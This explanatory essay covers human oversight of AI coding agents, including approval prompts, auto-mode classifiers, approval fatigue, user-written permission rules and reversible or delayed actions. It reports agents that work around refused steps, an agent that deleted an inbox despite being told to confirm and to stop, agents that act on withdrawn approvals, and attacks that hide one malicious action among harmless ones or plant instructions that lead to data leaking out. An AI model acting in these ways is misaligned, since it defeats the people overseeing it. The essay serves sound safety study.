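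Shared blind spots can also affect the evaluation of auto mode. Anthropic studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade the harm in each one. In 2.4 percent of the auto-mode sessions and 6.3 percent of those with manual approval, the model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. If the grading model overlooks the same things as the classifier, auto mode will look safer than it is. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

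Anthropic has an interest in good results, since it sells the agent, built the classifier, and selected and labelled the test cases. It reported that the classifier blocked 89 percent of dangerous commands in its study of 1,053 paid testers, a miss rate of 11 percent. But it also published a higher miss rate of 17 percent, which it called "the honest number", and said that auto mode could be a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

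*Measuring the Permission Gate* independently tested the classifier on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a miss rate of 81 percent, with an interval of 74 to 87 percent. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent on artificial attacks designed by Apollo Research, a safety company working with Anthropic.

These figures can all be right, because each applies to a different mix of actions. In the ambiguous tasks, the user's aim was clear, but the request didn't specify which objects the agent could touch or how much risk it could take. An operator can remove some of this ambiguity. If the administrator writes "compress the logs older than thirty days and delete nothing", the classifier can check the command to delete "backup_old" against an explicit limit, and it will probably make fewer mistakes than if she had asked only for disk space.

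## Checking with a person

The administrator may know something about "backup_old" that no program or model on the server can detect. She may remember making the folder, or she can ask the colleague who did. But her knowledge only helps if she reads the approval prompt and connects the command on her screen with last year's accounts. Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 measured how often people notice problems like this.

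### An experiment with 1,053 testers

The largest experiment comes from Anthropic, which hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked with Claude Code in a test environment and answered its approval prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

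They refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time. The classifier in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which gives the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Blocking every command that either the testers or the classifier refused would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. If the testers' mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, rather than six. The commands that the classifier missed were therefore probably harder for people to catch too.

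Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. The obvious explanation is approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes with many approval prompts. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

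The testers also had little reason to be careful, because the code wasn't theirs and a bad command could not destroy anything they cared about. The administrator has much more to lose when a command would delete her company's files. But people who know someone is evaluating them may take more care than usual, and real harmful commands are often less obvious than the ones in the study. The rate for a particular user could therefore be well above or below 13.6 percent.

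Anthropic sells the product that these results favour. It does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, and it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. The study is good evidence that people catch few problems when they click through frequent prompts about someone else's code, but much weaker evidence about an expert who reads three commands a day on a server she runs.

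### What approval and rejection rates can show

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users click without reading, although Anthropic takes the 97 percent rate for single steps as a sign that many do. If 999 steps in 1,000 are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of them.

By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets it run certain typed commands without asking. 62 percent had at some point turned off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for typed commands. Many of them had presumably decided that the prompts weren't worth answering.

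Rejections are a poor measure of prevented harm too. Suppose one step in a thousand is harmful and users catch 13.6 percent of the harmful ones, as the testers did. Users reject 3 percent of all steps, so only about one rejection in 220 would stop a harmful step. The others would come from people who wanted something done differently, had changed their minds or had misread the request.

The same goes for the 39 percent of plans that users reject. Users may reject a plan because of taste rather than an error they found, and the rejection rate leaves out the flawed plans they approved.

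Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is observational, since users chose their own mode. Serious unrequested harm was more common with manual approval (6.3 percent) than with auto mode (2.4 percent), but these are shares of the sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged. If those systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, auto mode's percentage would be lower even if both modes were equally safe.

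### Correcting plans and correcting steps

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment on whether people can recognise a flawed plan. The 248 participants, recruited online, worked with an agent on six simulated tasks: exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The agent used GPT-3.5, a 2023 model. Its plans were known to be correct for three of the tasks and flawed for the other three.

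Some participants could edit the plan before the agent started. Some could approve, correct or replace each action as it came up. Some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

| What people could correct | Average plan quality, out of 5 | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8 | 54% |
| Steps only | 3.8 | 53% |
| Plan only | 3.6 | 47% |
| Plan and steps | 3.7 | 56% |

Letting people edit the plans made the plans slightly worse on average. The overall differences in task completion were too small to be reliable, but editing helped in one task and hurt in another. In the currency task, the agent had put two transactions into one step, but its software could carry out only one action per step. Nobody completed the task with the original plan, while 10 to 13 percent of those who could edit it did. In the alarm task, the plan was already correct, and letting people edit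 it lowered the success rate from about 92 percent to under 80 percent.

Checking the agent's steps helped most with the trip to Japan. The plan was fine, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. About 5 percent of participants got a correct result when the agent acted alone, compared with about 22 percent when they could correct its actions. Most participants still ended up with a wrong result even when they could make corrections.

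He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. Among people who could not edit the plans, 79 to 97 percent trusted each flawed one, probably because the flawed plans looked as orderly as the good ones, with numbered steps that covered most of the request. One participant had "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". Being able to edit plans or correct steps did not make people better at judging when to trust the agent, but it increased their workload and lowered their confidence.

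The agent in this experiment was weak, and some of the flaws broke formatting rules that participants had only just learned in a tutorial. A 2026 model would make fewer mistakes, but they would probably be harder to spot because a better model also writes more convincing plans. The experiment also gives a reason to keep checking after a good plan, because its agent still got the task wrong in 235 of the 717 cases where the plan was perfect.

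People have similar trouble with finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code that visibly failed, or code with a silent defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily identified faulty code when it visibly failed, but they often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and some found evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it. Interviews by Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, suggest why this also happens in real work: some developers treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct.

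If people look closely mainly after something has failed, they are less likely to check approval prompts carefully. The administrator, for example, sees the command to delete "backup_old" before anything has gone wrong.

### Rules that users write in advance

Users can also decide what an agent may do before it starts work, when they aren't under pressure to say yes so that a half-finished task can continue. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. They supervised a scripted agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the tasks. The other seven went beyond them and included buying travel insurance for \$12, reading private messages and announcing publicly that the user was away.

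One group approved or refused every action. For another, a model had sorted the actions in advance. Eight could run without asking the user, and ten went to the user, including all seven unrequested ones. The remaining group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

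| Who decided | People | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions stopped | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 34 | 18 | 60% | 142 seconds |
| A model, then the user | 44 | 10 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| The user's own rules, then the user | 35 | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules stopped the fewest unrequested actions. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, only the difference between them and the people who approved every action remained statistically significant.

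The rules stopped little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which sent most decisions back to them during the day. They then approved 67 percent of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40 percent among people who decided on every action. Of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in the group with rules, participants had approved 133 when asked, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

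It isn't clear why the participants approved so many actions. They may have taken each prompt as a sign that their rules were working, but the experiment did not test this. They also saw only the actions they had chosen to be asked about. Many could have done better with a stricter rule. Both of the agent's attempts to read private information were unrequested, so a rule of "never" would have stopped them without interfering with the tasks, but 23 of the 35 people chose "ask". They could not have known when they wrote the rule that both attempts would be unrequested.

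Approving an action outside the original task can be reasonable. Every rule-writer who saw the agent's request to phone the airport about the flight approved it, and many people would be glad of the call. Other approvals are harder to defend. In 56 cases, a rule-writer was asked to approve an action they had ruled out entirely before the session, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. No real money or messages were at stake, so people may be stricter in real life, but these results suggest that a request in the middle of a task can lead people to approve something they had decided against in advance.

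Participants felt about equally in control under all three arrangements. An operator who asks users whether they feel in control will therefore learn little about how much they miss of what the agent does.

### What software practitioners say they do

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107 respondents, 48 percent said they read permission requests carefully, 34 percent said they skim them and 21 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

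About 77 percent of respondents also said they look more carefully when the agent asks to write or delete files or gain higher privileges, and 64 percent said they do so when a request is unexpected. If these descriptions are accurate, people should do much better with dangerous commands than with routine ones, yet the testers approved 86 percent of clearly dangerous commands. Practitioners may be more careful on their own machines than the testers were in a test environment, or they may overestimate how carefully they read. Survey answers alone cannot show which explanation is right.

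Some of the practitioners' habits make sense even if these people overestimate how attentive they are. They care about being able to undo actions, and one interviewee relies on backups and version control to reverse deletions. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether and how an action can be rolled back. About half of the survey respondents set limits before the agent starts, and a similar share check the result at the end. Approving steps is therefore only part of how people supervise agents, and someone who approves a reversible step without reading it may plan to check the result later.

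Refusing a step can also do less than the user expects. One interviewee refused several requests while an agent was debugging a program. The agent stopped asking but continued with a different approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the limits. Most approval prompts let a user reject a command but not the approach behind it. If the administrator refuses the command to delete "backup_old", the agent might try to free the same space by deleting "misc". She would have to tell it not to delete any folders.

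### How more prompts can make an agent less safe

*Oversight Has a Capacity* argues that if a reviewer's attention runs down, extra prompts about harmless steps can use up the attention needed for a dangerous step later. In the paper, Turan simulated a reviewer who gets tired.

Turan had a language model rate 125 actions by coding agents. He had labelled the actions himself and chosen them to include many hard cases. To catch every dangerous action, the model had to send practically every action to a person. Turan also had a language model play three reviewers, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. He takes this as evidence that many actions have no single correct label.

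He assumed how the human reviewer tires. After $\ell$ reviews, the simulated person catches a dangerous action with probability

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr),$$

where $C$ is the number of reviews the person can do before their attention starts to fade. With $C = 50$, sending every action to this reviewer let 39 percent of the dangerous ones through, while sending 72 percent of actions let 22 percent through. With $C = 10$, the best policy sent 64 percent of actions and let 56 percent of the dangerous ones through, compared with 69 percent when the reviewer saw everything.

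Attackers can exploit the same assumption. In another simulation, with $C = 25$, an attacker hid one malicious action among harmless ones. When the system sent 88 percent of routine actions to the reviewer, adding 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40 percent chance of approval. When it sent only 26 percent, the attack always failed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions.

Results from Anthropic's testers provide some evidence for the decline, but not for this curve. The testers caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, while Turan's reviewer starts by catching 100 percent. Turan proposes fitting the curve to data from real reviewers.

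Even if fatigue is real, more prompts don't always make an agent less safe. The number of harmful steps a person stops is the number of harmful steps they review multiplied by their average catch rate. If extra prompts reduce that rate from 17 to 5 percent, the person stops fewer harmful steps unless they review at least 3.4 times as many. If an operator switches from asking about a random tenth of steps to asking about all of them, the person reviews ten times as many harmful steps and stops about 5 percent of all harmful steps instead of 1.7 percent. Both results are poor, but asking about everything is better. The capacity argument works when the operator can tell in advance which steps are dangerous, because most of the extra prompts then concern harmless ones.

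Yan's experiment did not find that fewer prompts led to better decisions. People who saw ten prompts approved 46 percent of the unrequested actions, and people who saw all 18 approved 40 percent. Eighteen prompts in two or three minutes may be too few to tire anyone.

### The case for asking a person

A person who approves a deletion can answer for it to a manager or a customer, and some laws require human oversight for certain uses of AI. Both are reasons to involve a person even if they catch few mistakes. None of these experiments tested whether being answerable makes people more careful. It also seems unfair to blame someone for approving a command whose effect they could not see, as in the file-damage reports, where the prompts showed only commands.

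A better reason to ask is that people know things the system doesn't. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) points out that besides fixing errors, people can add context, preferences and expertise, and adjust the work when requirements change. The administrator's memory of what she put in "backup_old" is an example of such context.

The experiments hardly tested this either. Anthropic's testers worked on unfamiliar code, and the participants in the other permission and planning experiments supervised invented tasks. They had almost no private knowledge of the work, so the experiments mostly measured how well people read what was on the screen. A fairer test would use people's own projects and include commands that look routine to a stranger but alarming to the owner. Owners might still click "approve" without thinking. Until someone runs such a test, the low catch rates are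 weak evidence of how well a careful owner would review.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) test more directly whether better prompts help. They start with a case in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Planted instructions lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called "report.csv", and it then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool is allowed, the recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, so someone who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

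In their experiment, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
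| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The prompt built around the consequence showed the user's original limit at the top. Below it was a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice data, linked to the recorded events that supported it. The user had to decide whether the action broke the limit.

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. Arranging those facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is uncertain. After adjustment, the estimated rate of harmful approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the full log, with a plausible range from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either prompt.

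Even with the short description, these volunteers refused 45 percent of the harmful requests, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The tasks were different, but the setting probably helped too. The volunteers had no other work, they made only 12 decisions, and half of the requests were harmful. Someone who sees one harmful request a month is likely to be less alert. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare, and recommend testing how results change with the share of harmful requests.

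More informative prompts also take more time and effort. In the time it takes to judge 100 requests with the best prompt, a person could judge about 204 with the short description. If one request in a hundred is harmful, the person would stop an average of 0.76 harmful requests in that time with the best prompt and 0.92 with the short description, assuming that the extra prompts cause no fatigue. The best prompt is therefore most useful when the operator can select a small number of risky steps. None of these studies tested the combination of few prompts, full information and a reviewer who knows the system.

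A wrong consequence statement can also mislead people, and the volunteers saw only correct ones. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' program detected 107 of 120 violations. It reported that it lacked the evidence to decide on six and missed the other seven, so users would have received no warning about those seven. On the full server, a prompt could state that the command will permanently delete 40 gigabytes and that the software found no other copy. This would help the administrator far more than the bare command, provided the software had looked everywhere a copy might be.

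## Placing the checks and limiting the damage

In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people took about half a minute to judge a request with the most informative prompt. The administrator can't spend that long on every command, so she has to choose which steps deserve it.

Suppose she wants the agent to move the company's customer database to a new server. The hosting company put a full copy of the database there overnight, and the service is closed for maintenance during the move. The agent proposes this plan:

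1. Read the size and version of the old database.
2. Read the list of tables.
3. Read which programs use the database.
4. Read how much space is free on the new server.
5. Read the old server's settings.
6. Read the customers' email addresses.
7. Add the latest records to the copy.
8. Convert the copy to the format of the new database version.
9. Rebuild the copy's indexes, which speed up searches.
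10. Switch live traffic from the old database to the copy.
11. Email customers the new login address.
12. Delete the volume that holds the old database.

Steps 1 to 6 change nothing. Steps 7 to 9 change only the copy, and if they go wrong, the company can make another copy. Step 10 is easy to reverse for a few minutes, but once customers have placed orders in the new database, switching back loses those orders unless someone transfers them. Nobody can recall the email in step 11, and step 12 may destroy the only complete set of records.

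### Four places to put a check

The administrator could approve every step, approve the plan once, approve only the steps that are hard to undo, or review the finished work.

| Arrangement | Prompts | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every step | 12 | A wrong command or target in any step | Harm that builds up over several steps |
| Approve the plan once | 1 | Steps that are missing or in the wrong order | Wrong commands and departures from the plan |
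| Approve steps that are hard to undo | 3 | A wrong target in steps 10 to 12 | Faults in the plan or the copy |
| Review the finished work | 0 | Visible faults in the result | Anything that nobody can put right afterwards |

If she approves every step, nine of her twelve prompts concern steps that change nothing or that the agent can repeat. Each prompt also shows only one action. Hossain and colleagues use the term "cumulative authorization failure" for a series of permitted steps that together do something the user has forbidden. Suppose the administrator told the agent to write only to current customers, but in step 6 it saved a list that includes people who closed their accounts. The prompt for step 11 then shows a harmless message and a file called "customers.csv". In the experiment's twelve-step tasks, volunteers who could see the user's instructions and a full log still approved 20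 of 60 harmful requests.

Reading the whole plan can reveal that a step is missing, which a prompt about a single step can't show. This plan, for example, has no step that tests whether customers can log in before the agent deletes the old database. But the plan leaves out details, such as the ID of the volume in step 12. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, the option a user picks to approve a plan in Claude Code also sets how the software will check later steps, so a user who looks only at the plan may turn off later prompts by approving it.

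Software that asks the user only about steps that are hard to undo has to recognise those steps. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system for supervising agents, developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval and scrolling never does. Clicking a button may or may not be reversible, so a language model decides whether to ask the user.

Such labels can be wrong. Yan had a model sort tools by their descriptions into categories such as deleting or spending, then simulated a rule that forbade one category. The rule failed to stop 14 percent of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4 percent of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced misses to 11 percent but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7 percent. The test included many deliberately ambiguous tools, so ordinary ones might produce fewer errors.

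Labels on tools also don't help when one tool can run any command, as on the full server. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, bases its approval requests on the tool rather than the literal command. With a single database tool, it would treat steps 2 and 12 the same way.

Reviewing finished work involves the fewest interruptions and is enough for steps 7 to 9, but it comes too late for the email and the deletion. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* found that people missed small but important errors when reviewing an agent's record of its steps. A new layout helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

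Some reviewers read the agent's plan and hardly look at its work. Several developers interviewed by Dhanorkar treated the plan as a faithful record of what the agent had done, because reading a plan is much easier than reading code. If the agent departed from the plan, they would be reviewing steps it never took.

### Why four prompts are enough

The administrator can combine two of the arrangements. She approves the plan, lets the agent carry out steps 1 to 9, and then decides separately on steps 10, 11 and 12. That takes $1 + 3 = 4$ prompts.

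While reading the plan, she can add the missing login test, which the agent can run between steps 10 and 11. The later prompts can show her facts that nobody had when she approved the plan. Before the switch, she can compare the number of customer records in the old database with the number in the copy, which also serves as a review of the nine steps the agent has already taken. Before the email, she can read the final text and see who will receive it. Before the deletion, she can see the volume's number and the result of the login test.

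Eight more prompts would add little protection. An error in steps 7 to 9 wastes only the time it takes to make another copy, and steps 1 to 6 are harmless as long as the agent can't send what it reads to anyone outside the company. Extra prompts may also make the administrator less attentive. Anthropic's testers caught far fewer dangerous commands after fifty prompts than at the start. If the administrator moves one database after another, she reaches her fiftieth prompt during the fifth move if she approves every step, and during the thirteenth if she answers four prompts per move.

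She could avoid two more prompts by approving steps 10 to 12 together, but she would then authorise the deletion before anyone knew whether the new database worked. The service stays closed until step 10, so she should be available to answer when the agent finishes step 9. The deletion can wait until the next day.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in a system that helps scientists run large computations. Its agents can read logs and edit files in the user's project without asking. They must ask before submitting a computation, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands. They must also ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder, because a change there could alter their permissions.

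Few organisations seem to let agents work for long without a person stepping in. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened. Some of these systems may have had short tasks, so the figure doesn't show that longer runs failed.

### When step eight fails

Suppose the conversion in step 8 stops because 200 of the 50,000 customer records contain dates that the new version rejects. The agent could correct the dates or delete those records from the copy, then run the conversion again. Either repair would let the conversion finish and would change only the copy.

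Requiring the agent to ask whenever a repair needs a new password, machine or folder would not stop it from deleting the 200 records. The deletion does no harm at first, because the old database still contains them. The harm comes in step 12, which the administrator approved when it would only have removed a duplicate. That step would now destroy the only remaining record of 200 customers.

Her approval of the remaining steps should therefore lapse when the agent replaces a failed step with a different one. The agent may retry the same step, for example after a lost connection. If it plans to do anything else, the software should pause and show her the revised plan with the change marked. This adds a fifth prompt, where she can tell the agent to correct the dates and keep the records.

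Without the extra prompt, she might still notice the loss at step 10 if she compares 50,000 records with 49,800. But she approved the plan that morning and has heard of no problems since, so she may well not look closely.

User complaints suggest that departures from a plan are common. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified reports of failures and found 763, or 11.5 percent, in which the agent departed from the expected course, such as a plan the user had seen. Only 117 reports, or 1.8 percent, were about bad plans. Bad plans may be more common than that, because users who spot one can correct it before it does harm and may never complain. Still, the reports suggest that approving a plan leaves a large part of the problem unsolved.

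The software has to enforce the pause, because an agent may ignore an instruction to stop. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without confirming, and continued when she told it to stop.

The timing of the pause matters too. If a tool fails or the agent makes an important adjustment, a system in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) makes the agent review its work at the end of its response, before it reports to the user. That is useful for a research report, which the agent can still correct, but in the database move, the agent could delete the old volume before the review began.

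### Approvals that outlast the facts behind them

An approval can also become outdated even if the agent follows its plan exactly. The administrator might approve the deletion at five o'clock and learn at six that some customers can't log in. If she then withdraws her approval, the agent may still send a deletion request it has already prepared.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, found 17 published security faults of this general kind in three agent products, all since corrected. In 12 of them, the approval did not cover what the agent then did. In the other five, an approval stayed in force after the facts behind it had changed, for example after someone had rewritten an approved script.

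His remedy is to check the approval again at the moment the action takes effect. For step 12, the hosting company's system would delete the volume only if all of these conditions held at that moment:

- The administrator has approved this deletion and has not withdrawn her approval.
- The facts she relied on are still true, such as the number of records in the copy.
- The steps that must come first, such as the login test, are complete.
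- The request names the same volume and the same operation that she approved.
- Nobody has cancelled or replaced this run of the agent.

All of the evidence must belong to the same approval. Suppose she approves the switch for version 7 of the copy. The agent then changes the copy, and she approves version 8 but withdraws that approval after finding a fault. A badly written program might combine her version 7 approval, which is still in force, with evidence from the version 8 approval, which correctly shows that version 8 is the current one. It would then switch customers to a version she had rejected.

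Santos-Grueiro tested five models on tasks in which someone withdrew an approval or changed a relevant fact. When nothing alerted the models, all five mostly went ahead, even where they could have discovered the change by checking. A timely notice prevented nearly all unauthorised actions by the GPT and Claude models but fewer of those by Qwen and Gemma.

In a set of coding tasks, agents tried to publish 12 changes after someone had revoked their permission. A service that checked only whether its files had changed accepted all 12, while one that also checked the permission accepted none. In 11 of the 12 refused cases, the agent published to a test site instead, which its instructions allowed. Checking again added less than a millisecond on average.

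The method detects changes only in facts that someone has listed in advance. If nobody made the number of customer records a condition of the deletion, losing 200 records would not cancel the approval.

### Making mistakes cheaper

Even a good arrangement of checks will miss some errors, so the administrator also needs ways to limit the damage. One is an isolated workspace, where the agent's mistakes affect nothing outside. The copy on the new server is such a workspace in steps 7 to 9. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82 percent of practitioners said they were more willing to grant an agent permission in an isolated or controlled environment. But isolation ends at step 10, because the move is useless until customers can reach the new database.

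The workspace also has to be small enough. One practitioner interviewed gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but the agent changed others too.

Credentials that cover only the task limit what an agent can reach. During steps 1 to 9, the agent needs only to read the old database and change the copy, so its credentials should allow nothing else. After the administrator approves step 12, the system can issue a credential that permits deleting only this volume and expires after ten minutes. Such a limit would have stopped the agent at PocketOS, but it does not protect against deleting the right volume too early.

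The administrator should take a snapshot, a saved copy of the system's state, just before the switch and store it where the agent's credentials can't delete it. Restoring the snapshot erases anything recorded after it was taken. If the company receives 40 orders an hour and someone finds a fault after three hours, restoring it loses 120 orders. It also doesn't undo consequences outside the system, which *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* lists as a separate type of failure. For example, a customer may already have received goods for an order that the restored database does not contain.

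Delaying deletion is especially useful in this example. The agent can disconnect the old volume and schedule its deletion for 30 days later. If storing it for those 30 days costs \$40 and losing the records would cost \$100,000, the delay is worthwhile when the chance of needing the old records is above 1 in 2,500.

How long an action should stay reversible depends on how soon people would notice an error. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests giving the user about 30 seconds to cancel an action of medium risk. That is long enough to notice a wrong name at the top of an email, but a customer missing from the database may not complain until the next monthly bill. Keeping old data for longer allows such errors to be undone, but it can conflict with a promise or legal duty to erase the data.

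When an action can't be exactly undone, another action may make up for it. Zhai and colleagues trace this idea to the saga pattern, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described for databases in 1987. Each step $T_i$ has a compensating action $C_i$. If step $T_j$ fails, the system runs

$$C_{j-1},\; C_{j-2},\; \dots,\; C_1,$$

starting with the most recent completed step. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the pattern to groups of language-model agents, with independent checks on their work and a record of how the steps depend on each other.

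If the login test fails after the switch, the agent can send traffic back to the old database, transfer any new orders back and discard the copy. After step 11, it can only send a correction, which some customers will not read. After step 12, no compensating action is possible unless another copy survives. Compensating actions can also go wrong. For example, the agent may duplicate some orders when it transfers them back. Operators will need compensating actions less often if they provide tools whose effects can be reversed exactly.

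### Separating planning from execution

These measures are of little use if the agent can switch them off. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) proposes dividing the system into two programs. The first contains the language model and can only propose actions, with no access to files, the network or a command line. The second contains the tools and credentials but no model that plans. It checks each proposal before carrying it out, and the first program can neither read nor change the rules for these checks.

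The checks come in four stages. Fixed rules, such as a ban on changing system settings, settle most cases. A pattern matcher and a small trained classifier then look for signs of danger, and either can block the action. If they find only a possible threat, a different language model judges the proposed action. Cases that remain unclear go to a person, and if nobody answers within 300 seconds, the system blocks the action. The system also saves the current state before any destructive action it allows.

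To test the design, Fokou assumed that an attacker already controlled the model and sent harmful actions directly to the second program. With default settings, the program blocked 98.9 percent of 280 attacks, letting about three through, and blocked no harmless actions. With the strictest settings, it blocked every attack. Fokou built the system and reported the test himself, so independent attackers might do better.

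The results also provide little evidence about honest mistakes. The checking program is designed not to read the conversation between user and agent, so that an attacker can't influence it through that conversation. As a result, it may not have the information that the agent removed 200 customers after step 8, and the later deletion would look like an ordinary request.

Refusing by default can also cause harm. If the administrator misses the prompt for step 10, the service stays closed until someone notices. Fokou also acknowledges that restoring a saved state can't unsend emails or undo actions on other companies' systems, and recommends human approval for those.

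### How far autonomy should go

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue against building the most autonomous systems at all. They rank agents by how much control people give up. Systems that write and run new code on their own rank highest.

Their best argument is that the risk to people grows as they hand over more control, while full autonomy brings no clear benefit that a partly autonomous system could not provide. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that reviewing an agent's output does not reliably catch its errors, and concludes that people need to supervise the agent while it works.

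The main objection is that a person in the loop may not provide much control, as the testers who approved 86 percent of dangerous commands showed. Whether an agent writes and runs code is also a poor measure of danger, since it can do both on a disposable copy without being able to harm anyone. The argument is much stronger for steps 10 to 12 than for converting a copy.

Kambhampati and colleagues would allow an agent to act without a person's approval if a sound outside program had verified its plan. This is attractive because the guarantee does not depend on the model or on anyone's attention. In the database move, such a program could block the deletion unless every record in the old database also existed in the new one, so it would always catch the 200 missing customers.

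However, most tasks have no complete formal description, and blocked agents often fail to finish their work. The evidence for such methods is also weak. Dantas and colleagues gave seven of the nine main claims in their survey the lowest certainty rating, so further studies may well produce very different figures. A program can compare two lists of records but can't determine from them whether customers should receive an email at all, so the administrator should use a program for the comparison and decide about the email herself.

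Anthropic and some of its customers prefer automatic checks to routine human approval. Their best argument is that frequent prompts take up people's time and catch few problems, while a classifier works to the same standard all night. In *Running auto mode in production*, Anthropic quotes Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro. He started an agent at 10 p.m., and it worked until 5 a.m. and left him three proposed code changes. The task was suited to this because the agent could measure its own progress and a person could still reject the changes in the morning.

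The main objection is that the classifier misses some harmful actions, and a single one may be enough to lose a database. Anthropic chose which customers to quote, yet all three companies in its account keep people involved in some steps. Zhou reviews what the agent writes about his colleagues' code before it goes out. Chad Kunsman of the software company Gusto switches out of auto mode and checks every action by hand when he works on production systems. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health does not let the classifier approve messages to other people.

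These exceptions closely match steps 10 to 12. None of the three positions justifies running those steps unchecked, so the practical disagreement is mainly about steps 1 to 9. For these earlier steps, an isolated copy and limited credentials can keep the possible loss small, whichever position is right.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

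The article does not require a person to approve each step. Its strictest rule concerns systems that use faces or other biometric data to identify people at a distance. With some exceptions, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The 2027 date is for uses that the Act lists, including recruitment and credit, and the 2028 date is for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

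Moving an ordinary customer database would not normally count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, but screening job applicants normally would. Adding an approval prompt to a screening agent would probably not be enough to comply, because Article 26 requires the organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Someone who approves every rejection without being able to interpret it would not meet that standard.

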